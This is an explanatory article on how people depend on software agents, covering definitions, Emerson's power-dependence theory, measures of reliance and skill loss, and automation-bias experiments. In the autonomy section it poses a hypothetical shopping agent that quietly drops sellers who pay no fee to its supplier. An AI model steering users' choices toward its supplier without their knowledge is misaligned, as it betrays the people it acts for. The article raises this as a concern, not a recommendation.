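# Human dependence on software agents and its effects on judgement, skill and autonomy

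## What it means to depend on a software agent

People and organisations depend on software agents to the degree that they would do worse if they lost the agents that now act for them. A software agent is a program that pursues a goal over several steps, taking actions such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a shop. People have long handed arithmetic, memory and navigation to machines, and much of what researchers know about the effects comes from studying those machines. Agents reopen the question of these effects because they can take over most of a decision, including parts that people used to keep for themselves.

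Personal agents came into wide use in the autumn of 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's agent, Muse, between 8 September and 21 October (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). About a quarter of those who have set it up use it on any given day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case*). OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended it on 2 December to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

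### What a software agent is

Computer scientists defined agents long before language models, the text-generating systems that drive most of today's agents. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites, counted anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. Wooldridge and Jennings gave a narrower definition in the same year, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes. Their agent works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it and takes the initiative. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying current products, more specifically defines an agent as a system that has a language model as controller, keeps a record from one interaction to the next, plans several steps towards the user's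 goal, uses outside tools, and may act without a person approving every step.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions and treated agency as a matter of degree. They describe systems as varying in their freedom from outside direction, their effect on their surroundings, the complexity of their goals, and the range of their tasks. Like most of the field, they call freedom from outside direction "autonomy", but "latitude" is less confusing where a person's autonomy is also at issue. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that latitude depends on how someone has configured the system. The tools available to the system determine what actions it can take. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can be configured to ask before each payment or to pay without asking.

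A software agent can carry out actions that more familiar programs leave to the user. A calculator performs an operation and returns a number. A recommender, such as the program that ranks films on a streaming service, offers options, often unasked, and leaves the person to choose. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, including what the person wants in the first place, but leaves the person to act on the answer. *How are AI agents used?* gives the example of investment, where a language model can describe different strategies and an agent can execute the trades. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a chatbot produces a single output in response to a query, whereas an agent produces a stream of intermediate actions faster than its user can meaningfully review them, so the user also becomes an overseer.

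These differences lie more in how people use a program than in which product they use. Dots are a feature of ChatGPT, so the same subscriber may ask it a question and give it a task on the same day. The tasks have also grown quickly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) described an agent that would arrange a whole overseas holiday by breaking the goal into parts, making a plan and carrying it out, but judged that agents could not quite do all of this yet. By October 2026 Muse could book its users' travel.

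### The parts of a decision

A decision has at least six parts: framing the question, finding options, weighing them, choosing, carrying out the choice and checking the result. People rarely go through these in order, and they often skip one. A person can hand over some parts to a software agent and keep others.

| Part | What the household does alone | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Asks whether it needs a new set, and how much to spend | Raise the question unprompted; propose a budget |
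| Finding options | Visits shops and websites | Search many sellers at once |
| Weighing | Compares price, size, picture and reviews | Rank the sets by criteria that the household gave, or by inferred ones |
| Choosing | Picks a set | Select one, with or without asking |
| Carrying out | Pays and arranges delivery | Sign in to the shop, pay and book the delivery |
| Checking | Sees whether the set works and the price was fair | Track the delivery, watch the price, request a refund |

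Current products leave part of the decision to the user. ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases only with the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

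In that example, nobody in the household had asked the agent for anything. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request. A program that finds ways to help before anyone asks fits this definition only if the user's original permission counts as a standing request. The agent has already framed the problem and searched for a solution, and will carry it out if the person approves, so the person only has to accept or refuse.

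Approval is probably enough for a refund, but it gives a person only limited choice over the television itself, because they never see the sets the agent discarded. Whoever controls the search and ranking has already made much of the decision. Osmonbekov observes that shopping through Muse gives Meta greater influence over which sellers people discover, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. These facts don't prove that the ranking is skewed, but they show why it matters which part of a decision a person hands over, even when they still approve the purchase.

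### Use, reliance, overreliance and dependence

Use is the broadest of these terms and covers any case in which a machine plays a part in a task. Reliance is narrower and means acting on a machine's advice, or letting it act, in a given case. Someone who asks an agent to suggest televisions but buys a different one on a friend's recommendation has used the agent without relying on it.

Overreliance means following an agent when the person would have done better not to. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Both definitions depend on how a case turned out, so a person can overrely without being foolish. Suppose an agent picks the better of two phone contracts 95 times in 100, while a customer picks the better one 80 times in 100 and cannot tell which of the agent's picks are bad. The customer's sensible policy is to follow the agent every time.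 But in some of the five cases where the agent is wrong, the customer would have chosen correctly alone, and those cases count as overreliance. A count of such cases therefore means little unless it is compared with the opposite error, ignoring advice that was right. Researchers have several formulas for making that comparison.

A person or organisation depends on a software agent to the extent that they would do worse without it, given the alternatives they have. Records of use cannot measure this on their own, because they usually don't show how the user would manage without the agent. Someone who uses an agent once a year to file a complicated tax return may depend on it far more than someone who asks one about the weather every morning but could look out of the window. Dependence also varies with the time allowed for adjustment. An office that loses its agents will probably be worse off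 on the first day than a year later, when its staff have found a substitute or relearned the work.

A person can overrely on an agent without depending on it, and the reverse is also possible. A skilled cook who follows a bad recipe from an agent overrelies on it but could easily do without it. A blind person who uses an agent to read printed letters may depend on it heavily and rarely go wrong by trusting it.

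### Emerson's account of dependence

The phrase "given the alternatives they have" has a precedent in sociology. Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) proposed that actor A's dependence on actor B rises with A's "motivational investment in goals mediated by B", or how much A has at stake, and falls as those goals become more available outside the relation. Emerson claimed only these two directions and wrote that exactly how the variables combine was an empirical question.

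He insisted that the cost of the alternatives also affects dependence. An employee depends less on the present employer if he could take another job at little cost, for instance in travel. A job at the far end of the country would reduce his dependence less. Similarly, in his example of a home builder, the builder depends more on a loan agency the more he wants the house, and less the more readily other agencies would lend.

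Emerson had mainly other social relations in mind when he wrote of alternatives, but his wording covers any other route to the goal, including a person's own ability. If a household gets worse at shopping because an agent does it all, it becomes more dependent on the agent, even if the agent has not improved and televisions matter no more to the household than before. Its dependence also rises if the local shops close. Lost skill is one of several sources of dependence, and someone who never had the skill can be just as dependent.

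Emerson's real subject was power. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Power in this sense exists even when nobody exercises it. Emerson's actors are people or groups, so in his terms someone who relies on a software agent depends on the company that supplies it and can change, reprice or withdraw it. The company depends on its users too, though not much on any one of them. Osmonbekov reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, puts the company's income from its apps at several hundred dollars a year for each American user. Meta loses roughly that much if one of them leaves, while the person leaving may have to rebuild the way they handle their post and shopping. Emerson wrote that the weaker party can remedy this directly by caring less about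 the goal or by finding other ways to reach it. Trying a second agent or occasionally shopping without one would be examples of the latter.

### A driver, a manager and a patient

A driver who navigates by GPS relies on it at nearly every junction. The device finds and ranks the routes and selects one, while the driver picks the destination, steers and watches the road. How much she depends on it varies with the trip. On her daily commute she could switch it off and lose a few minutes at most, but a courier with forty addresses in a strange city and no map could lose most of a day's work. Overreliance is different from dependence, and occurs when she follows the device into a street that a sign in plain view marks as closed.

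The manager with a good assistant gives up more of the decision than the driver does. The assistant reads the post, decides which matters reach the manager and settles many small ones alone, and so largely frames the remaining issues before the manager hears of them. If the assistant resigned, the manager would struggle for a few weeks and then find a replacement. The manager depends on the assistant, but few people would call the manager diminished by this, and the hours saved may well improve the decisions the manager still makes.

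The law helps make this arrangement tolerable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has principles on disclosing information, the scope of authority, loyalty and delegating to subagents. An assistant who secretly took commission from the stationery supplier would breach the principle of loyalty. It is unsettled whether the company behind a software agent owes its users anything equivalent, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

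A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to the heart to keep it beating at a proper rate. For some patients, life is at stake and there are few alternatives, so their dependence is about as great as it can be under both Emerson's account and the definition above. Yet they lose no decision-making capacity, because the device takes over no part of their decisions. Overreliance hardly arises either, because the device gives them no advice to accept or refuse. Like users of an agent, though, they are exposed to whoever maintains and replaces the technology they depend on.

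A fair objection is that a pacemaker does bodily work, whereas an agent does the very thing that people might forget how to do. This may turn out to be right, but it needs evidence about what happens to people who use agents. Showing that they would struggle without the agent is not enough.

### Judgement, skill and autonomy

Such evidence could concern judgement, skill or autonomy. Judgement is how well a person assesses the case at hand, including the agent's output. Skill is how well they could later do the task unaided. Autonomy is the capacity to decide by one's own values and reasons, though philosophers disagree about what that requires.

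Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the thinking or remembering that a task needs. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish it from a loss of autonomy. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, the work of more than 100 experts, describes it as "reducing one's own cognitive engagement and therefore ability to act with autonomy" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). But offloading doesn't always reduce autonomy. A person who writes a shopping list has offloaded some remembering and is no less free in what they buy.

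A person's judgement can worsen temporarily while their skill and autonomy stay the same. For example, a tired buyer might accept an agent's poor choice of television one evening, but could still choose as competently as ever, and by the same values, when rested and without the agent the next day.

A person can lose a skill while their judgement still looks excellent. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a system improves what a person and machine achieve together in the short term while weakening what the person can do alone. An accountant who has stopped adding columns in her head may still catch every error in a spreadsheet and run her practice as she sees fit, so nobody would notice that she had lost the skill until the spreadsheet failed.

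Autonomy is harder to observe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether users evaluate a system's outputs appropriately from whether they retain control over their own deliberation and action. Suppose a household shops for a television with an agent that leaves out every seller that does not pay a fee to the agent's supplier. The household may compare the remaining televisions carefully, and be as able as ever to shop without the agent, but the supplier's priorities have influenced its choice without its knowledge. An agent can also increase a person's autonomy without improving their skill or judgement. For example, someone who cannot read official letters in the local language, and has had to let a relative deal with them, may start managing their own affairs with an agent's help.

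## How reliance and dependence are measured

Researchers measure reliance by comparing a person's decisions before and after they see a machine's advice. To measure dependence, they have to test how the person manages without the machine. Most existing measures are of reliance, and many come from an experiment that psychologists call a judge-advisor system, in which a person (the judge) gives an answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice in the right cases, and 20 of them collected a first answer before showing the advice.

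### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes as the most common measure of advice taking:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge did not move, 1 means the judge adopted the advice completely, and a negative weight means the judge moved away from it.

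Average weights are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu. They can be higher when the advice comes from a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which general practitioners assessed cancer risk with AI advice and gave it an average weight of about 0.54. The paper adds that moving halfway towards the advice, a weight of 0.5, is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the judge's first estimate. This also assumes that the adviser is about as accurate as the judge. If the adviser is much more accurate, 0.5 is too low.

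Different behaviour can produce the same average. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved three-tenths of the way towards the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore estimate separately how likely each person is to decline advice, adopt it or compromise.

The formula also works poorly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If a judge first estimates 100, is advised 101 and settles on 104, the weight is 4. Researchers often discard close cases and clip the weights, counting any above 1 as 1 and any below 0 as 0. Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping can hide the true size of the effect. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) calculates weights only from rounds in which the advice was at least five units from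 the first estimate, and checks whether other thresholds change the result.

Discarding cases where the advice is close to the person's initial estimate has a drawback too. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very near or very far from their own estimate than to advice in between. The average weight of advice therefore depends partly on which distances the researchers keep. Near advice also made people more confident, even when they did not change their estimate. Someone unsure whether to act on an estimate of 100 might act after hearing 101, and the weight of advice would still be 0.

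The formula's most serious gap for measuring overreliance is that it omits the correct answer. A judge who moves all the way to a wrong number gets the same weight as one who moves all the way to the right one. The measure also needs a numerical scale, so it doesn't suit a choice such as whether to approve a loan.

### Switching and holding firm

For choices of that kind, researchers can count how often the final answer matches the machine's, or how often people change their answer after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found each count in eight of the 22 studies. Neither count shows whether the machine was right, and matching answers are weak evidence of reliance because the person may have reached the same answer alone.

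Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that avoid both problems:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was first wrong, the machine was right and the person switched / all cases in which the person was first wrong and the machine was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was first right, the machine was wrong and the person held firm / all cases in which the person was first right and the machine was wrong

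Suppose a bank's loan officer decides on 100 applications, sees a machine's recommendation for each and may then revise her decision. She never changes a decision that matches the recommendation.

| Who was right at first | Applications | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the machine | 25 | 20 |
| Only the officer | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

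The officer's relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.8, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. She makes 84 correct decisions with the machine. She would have made 70 alone, and the machine alone would have made 85. If she had always picked the right answer when she and the machine disagreed, she would have made 95.

The ratios leave out the 65 applications on which the officer and the machine agreed. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell from three identical answers whether the person relied on the machine or on herself. This is reasonable, but the ratios therefore miss any effect of the machine's agreement. In the five cases where both were wrong, the officer might have looked again and found her mistake if the machine had not agreed with her.

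Both ratios are needed because a person can raise one by lowering the other. An officer who always followed the machine would have a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a milder version of this trade-off. People whose explanations included examples switched to correct advice more often than people whose explanations were based only on features of the case, but they kept their own answer less often when the advice was wrong.

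A single overall figure can hide the trade-off between following right advice and overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). If most of the advice is right, people can improve their overall figure simply by following it more.

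The number of correct decisions cannot replace the ratios either. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate how people rely on a machine with how good their decisions are. In the loan example, a second officer who switched in 24 of the 25 cases and held firm in none of the ten would also make 84 correct decisions. Her ratios would be 0.96 and 0, so the bank would probably want to train her differently from the first officer.

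A low relative self-reliance score doesn't show that someone was careless. The customer who sensibly follows the agent on every phone contract would score 0, and Schemmer and colleagues accept that this policy is best when nobody can detect the machine's errors.

Someone also has to know the right answers, which is difficult in practice. A bank may find out which borrowers repaid, but it rarely learns whether the people it refused would have.

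### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

The officer did slightly worse with the machine than it did alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more. But six of her 11 avoidable mistakes came from following it when her own judgement was right, which suggests the opposite. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed the same contradiction in published experiments and devised a measure that resolves it in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

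They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the machine's answer when it differs from their own. The officer and the machine disagreed on 35 applications. She followed the machine on 26 of them, 20 where it was right and six where it was wrong, so her reliance level is 26/35, or 0.74. With perfect selection she would have followed it 25 times, a level of 0.71, so by this measure she followed it once too often.

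The next step is to ask how much that one extra case cost her. The calculation uses four scores:

- B, the officer's actual score, is 84.
- R₀, the score from the better of two fixed policies, always following the machine or never following it, is 85.
- R, the best score she could achieve by choosing case by case, is 95.
- Rₘ, the best score she could achieve while still following the machine 26 times, is 94. She would follow it in all 25 cases where only it was right, and in one where it was wrong.

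Guo and colleagues then split her shortfall into two parts and divide each by R − R₀, the most that she could gain by combining her judgement with the machine's:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = (95 − 94) / 10 = 0.1

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = (94 − 84) / 10 = 1.0

She therefore lost one correct decision by following too often and ten by following in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to more than 1 because she scored below the machine alone. Trusting the machine a little less would barely help her. She needs a better way to recognise bad recommendations. She already has some ability to do this, since an officer who followed the machine in 26 disagreements chosen at random would average only about 81 correct decisions.

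Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their lost performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

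The method depends heavily on the best achievable score, which is often hard to establish. The figure of 95 assumes that the officer could have identified the bad recommendations from the files. If she couldn't, her best policy would be to follow the machine every time, R would fall to 85, and the same officer would count as relying on it too little. When every case is different, researchers can only estimate limits for R. Guo and colleagues get an upper limit by treating the observed cases as though their outcomes were fully predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. The loan example uses the upper limit.

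An advantage of Guo and colleagues' method is that the researcher can set a payoff for each outcome. The example treats every mistake as equally bad, but a bank may lose far more from a borrower who defaults than from a good customer it turns away. Setting payoffs allows a few mistakes with large losses to outweigh many with small ones.

### Why none of these measures dependence

Weight of advice, the two ratios and the decision-theoretic losses all describe decisions people make with the machine present, so they do not measure dependence, which concerns what would happen without it. Two loan officers could have identical results in the table above but differ greatly in dependence if one could turn to an experienced colleague and a second credit-scoring service while the other worked alone in a small branch.

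The gap between the officer's assisted score of 84 and her unaided score of 70 comes closer to measuring dependence. It suggests that she would make 14 more mistakes in every 100 decisions if the machine failed tomorrow and had no replacement. But the unaided score comes from first answers she gave knowing that advice would follow, so she may have taken less care than she would over final answers. The gap also describes a single moment, so it cannot show whether using the machine has changed what she can do.

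### Removal tests

A removal test measures how well people perform without the machine, before and after a period of using it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for a person's unassisted capability at the start, K₁ for the same capability later, and ΔK for the difference:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Suppose the loan officer works with the machine for six months, then decides on 100 new applications of similar difficulty without it and gets 64 right. Her ΔK is 64 − 70, or −6. This alone doesn't show that the machine caused the fall, since the economy may have changed or the new applications may have been harder after all. A control group of officers who worked without the machine would help settle this. If their average fell from 70 to 69 over the same six months, the best estimate of the machine's effect would be −6 − (−1), or −5.

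The bank might never notice this decline from her assisted work. Suppose the machine is as accurate as before and is right in the six cases she can no longer judge alone. The number of cases where only the machine is right at first would rise from 25 to 31. If she switched to its answer in 26 of those and still held firm in four of the ten where only she was right, she would make 84 correct decisions, the same as before. Her relative AI reliance would rise from 0.80 to 0.84, but the number of extra mistakes she would make without the machine would grow from 14 to 20.

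Researchers who test people without a software agent must decide what other help to remove. Removing all help measures unaided performance, which is the right test of lost skill. To measure dependence, researchers should remove only the agent and let people use whatever they would otherwise turn to, such as a colleague or a printed checklist. They must also choose how soon to test, since people adjust over time to losing the agent.

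An experiment can include unaided work without being a removal test. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI predictions. By comparing the two sessions, they found that wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. The experts had no later session without the AI, so the experiment could not show whether using it had changed their skill.

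Fan argues that the unaided test should cover the same topics as the assisted work, include unfamiliar problems, and take place under supervision after a delay. In a reanalysis of data from 181 university students, for example, the students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. Fan could not attribute the gap to AI because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes. Experiments with better-matched tests have found effects on unaided performance ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive.

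### Planted errors

When a machine makes few mistakes, it can take a long time to find out how people respond to them. The officer's relative self-reliance of 0.4 is based on only ten applications. If her true chance of keeping her own decision were 40% each time, ten cases could easily produce any result from 0.1 to 0.7. To observe more mistakes, researchers plant errors or choose cases they know the machine gets wrong.

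Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios this way with 200 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their model was 86% accurate, but they chose each participant's 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw the advice without explanations kept their own answers despite it in about 72% of the relevant cases. That figure may not apply to ordinary use, because people who repeatedly see strange advice may grow suspicious, even without being told how accurate the model is. Someone who sees one bad recommendation in seven has less reason for suspicion.

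A detection rate depends on the kind of error as well as on the people looking for it. An officer would probably notice an application with an income of £3 million instead of £30,000, but might miss a plausible salary that the applicant's payslips contradict. Researchers who plant errors in real work must also be able to undo any that go unnoticed.

Software agents complicate the method further. A loan officer can accept or reject a single recommendation, but Mitchell and colleagues describe how someone supervising an agent may have to follow its plans, the tools it selects and the information it passes to them. If a researcher alters one account number among hundreds of steps and the supervisor misses it, the supervisor may, for example, have looked at the step and misjudged it, or may never have opened it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher also needs a record of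 what the supervisor did.

### Usage logs

Usage logs can show which sources a person opened, how long an approval took and how much of a draft remained in the final version. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests several measures of this kind for language models, because conversations lack the clear sequence of first answer, advice and final answer that older measures need. One is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Another tracks how far a user adopts the model's suggestions over a session.

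These measures are useful for studying long conversations, but they can be interpreted in more than one way. A user may leave a draft unchanged because they checked every sentence and found nothing wrong, while a user who rewrites half of it may have improved only the style and kept a false claim. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend observing whether people verify outputs as well as whether they adopt them, which would help distinguish these cases.

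They also propose judging reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted, since many uses, such as relationship advice, have no agreed correct answer. Overreliance would mean that the user relied on the model and did not get the desired outcome. This makes more uses measurable, but it can count bad luck as a mistake, and it includes cases where the user would have failed anyway, like the five applications that both the officer and the machine got wrong.

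Logs can cover far more people than experiments can. The largest set Fan discusses, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on more than four million conversations with an AI assistant. It classifies roughly 57% as augmentation, in which the user works with the assistant, and 43% as automation, in which the user hands over the task. Fan notes that such logs contain neither K₀ nor K₁. An expert who delegates a familiar task to save time may leave the same log as a beginner who cannot do the task. To connect usage with skill, Fan proposes linking consenting students' conversations to later tests they take without AI.

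### Self-report scales

Other researchers ask people directly how dependent they are. One questionnaire, the LLM-D12, has 12 statements that people rate on a six-point scale. Six of the statements concern instrumental dependency, or needing a language model to get things done, and the other six concern relational dependency, or needing it as something like a companion. Researchers have translated the questionnaire into several languages, including Arabic. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) cites several of the competing scales for dependence on chatbots, generative AI and large language models.

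Before relying on such a scale, researchers check whether it works as intended. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026) shows the usual steps. It used factor analysis, a statistical method, to test whether answers to the six instrumental statements tend to rise and fall together, and separately from answers to the relational ones. A common guideline calls for at least ten participants per statement, or 120 for this scale, though larger samples give more stable results. The researchers gave the questionnaire to 55 of the participants again a week later to see whether their answers were consistent. They also collected answers to questionnaires on trust in language models, attitudes to AI, internet addiction and enjoyment of thinking, to compare with the dependency scores.

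A scale can pass these checks without measuring how much worse someone would do without the language model. The checks compare the scale with other questionnaires, so they show how people's descriptions of themselves relate to each other. None of them tests how participants perform a task when the model is taken away. The scale may still show how people feel, which is perhaps the main purpose of the relational statements. Someone who would be distressed to lose a chatbot has a real problem even if their work would not suffer.

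People's accounts of their own reliance are only a rough guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. For the use of the AI's explanations, the correlation was 0.26 and the share about 7%. Self-reports therefore provide some information about reliance, but they would often be wrong about how much a particular person relies on a machine.

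Opinions and behaviour can also change independently of each other. In the hotel review experiment, participants who saw explanations switched to correct advice in about 39% of the relevant cases, compared with 30% for those who did not, yet the two groups reported almost identical trust. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants favoured advice from AI, but neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour when money was at stake.

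Dependence is probably even harder for people to report than reliance. They can at least remember whether they followed advice, but someone who has used an agent for every tax return in the past five years has had no chance to find out how well they would do without it.

### What randomisation can show

Even an accurate measure of a change can leave its cause unclear. Fan sorts studies of AI and skill by what the researchers assigned at random, which determines what they can conclude.

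The strongest studies randomly assign people to different versions of the same software. A bank might give half its officers a version that shows its recommendation at once, and the other half a version that first asks for their own decision. If the groups' scores when working without the software later differ by more than chance would explain, the design caused the difference. Fan found three experiments of this kind, including one in which about 1,000 school pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave answers, a chatbot that gave hints, or no chatbot.

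Other experiments randomise only who has access to the machine. They can show whether access changes unaided performance on average, but not why some people gain or lose more than others. Suppose officers who read the machine's reasons keep their skill, while those who just click "accept" lose it. Reading the reasons may have protected the first group, or they may have been more conscientious from the start. Such comparisons are common, but they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison they accompany.

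When researchers use logs rather than a randomised experiment, even the average effect of using an agent is uncertain. Heavy users may score lower without the agent because using it weakened their skills, or because less skilled people sought more help. Logs can still reveal patterns worth testing, and they may be the only evidence available on millions of people.

Even the best of these experiments did not randomise how much thinking people did for themselves. As Fan points out, a person can click through hints passively or carefully check a complete answer from the machine. People plausibly keep their skills when they continue to do the difficult parts of a task, but these experiments provide weaker evidence for this than for the effects of different designs.

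To measure reliance, a researcher can show a loan officer advice on a random selection of loan applications, withhold it on the rest, and compare her decisions. This doesn't work for skill, because what the officer learns or forgets on one application affects how she handles the next. The researcher has to randomly assign each person to work with or without advice, or assign whole branches if colleagues help each other, and so needs far more participants.

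Randomised experiments can also have unrepresentative participants. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks with little connection to their expertise. A bank could not safely assume that its officers would behave the same way.

### Composite indices

Some researchers have tried to combine performance with and without the machine into a small set of indices. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* proposes four. They use the scores of the person alone (Q_H), the machine alone (Q_A) and the two together (Q_HA):

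- The Cognitive Amplification Index is the gain over the better of the two alone: (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A). For the loan officer it is (84 − 85)/85, or about −0.01.
- The Dependency Ratio is the machine's score divided by the joint score: Q_A / Q_HA. For the officer it is 85/84, or about 1.01.
- The Human Reliance Index is 1 minus the Dependency Ratio, or about −0.01.
- The Human Cognitive Drift Rate is the change in the person's unaided score per unit of time. If the officer falls from 70 to 64 in six months, it is −1 point a month.

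The Dependency Ratio does not measure dependence in the sense needed here, because it leaves out the person's unaided score. If the officer's assisted score is 84, the ratio is 1.01 whether she could make 70 correct decisions alone, 64, or none. The ratio can also make a capable person look dependent. An officer who scored 85 unaided, the same as the machine, and 95 with its help would have a ratio of 0.89, which is in the range the paper labels "AI-dominated". The Human Reliance Index is 1 minus this ratio, so it has the same defects.

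The drift rate is more useful because it measures how quickly a person's removal-test results change. It would have shown the officer's decline even though her assisted score stayed the same. However, its definition does not include a control group, so it cannot separate the machine's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in those six months.

So far the indices have been tried only in a simulation. Each run had 1,000 simulated problem-solvers, which learned nearly 50 times faster when they worked alone than when they used AI, and could lose skill through reliance on it. Those that always delegated ended up with very little skill, but this followed from the rules the researchers had chosen. Under those rules, the indices can distinguish full delegation from mixed and minimal use. The researchers say the simulation does not estimate how fast real people lose skills, and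 that this would have to be measured in studies with human participants.

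## When people accept a machine's advice without checking it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes two kinds of error that result. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information. For example, a driver might follow her GPS into a street that a sign marks as closed. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine failed to detect it. A driver might reverse into a low wall because her parking sensor did not sound.

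Complacency, anchoring and trust can each look like automation bias to an observer. Complacency is when a person stops monitoring a machine because they expect it to work. It can cause omission errors, but automation bias also includes cases where someone sees contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Anchoring is a bias towards the first answer a person sees, whether from a machine, a colleague or a price tag. Trust is an attitude, so a person can trust a machine and still check it, or distrust it and follow it because they are tired.

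Deferring to a machine is justified when a person has good reason to think that the machine is more likely than they are to be right, and that checking its advice would not improve the result enough to be worth the effort. The customer who follows an agent's advice on every phone contract has good reason to think both, so this deference is not a bias.

These distinctions affect what an organisation should do about the errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that terms like "over-reliance" can mislead people about why the errors happen. Organisations often respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

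### A simulated cockpit

To test whether people are biased towards a machine's advice, researchers need a task in which people could have checked that advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the plane and recommended actions. Skitka's NASA report describes the experiment in more detail.

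Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever the plane passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map never did. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

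Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map in front of them showed the mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

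Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If each of those 12 events had mattered twice as much as each of the others, the aid would have done slightly more harm than good.

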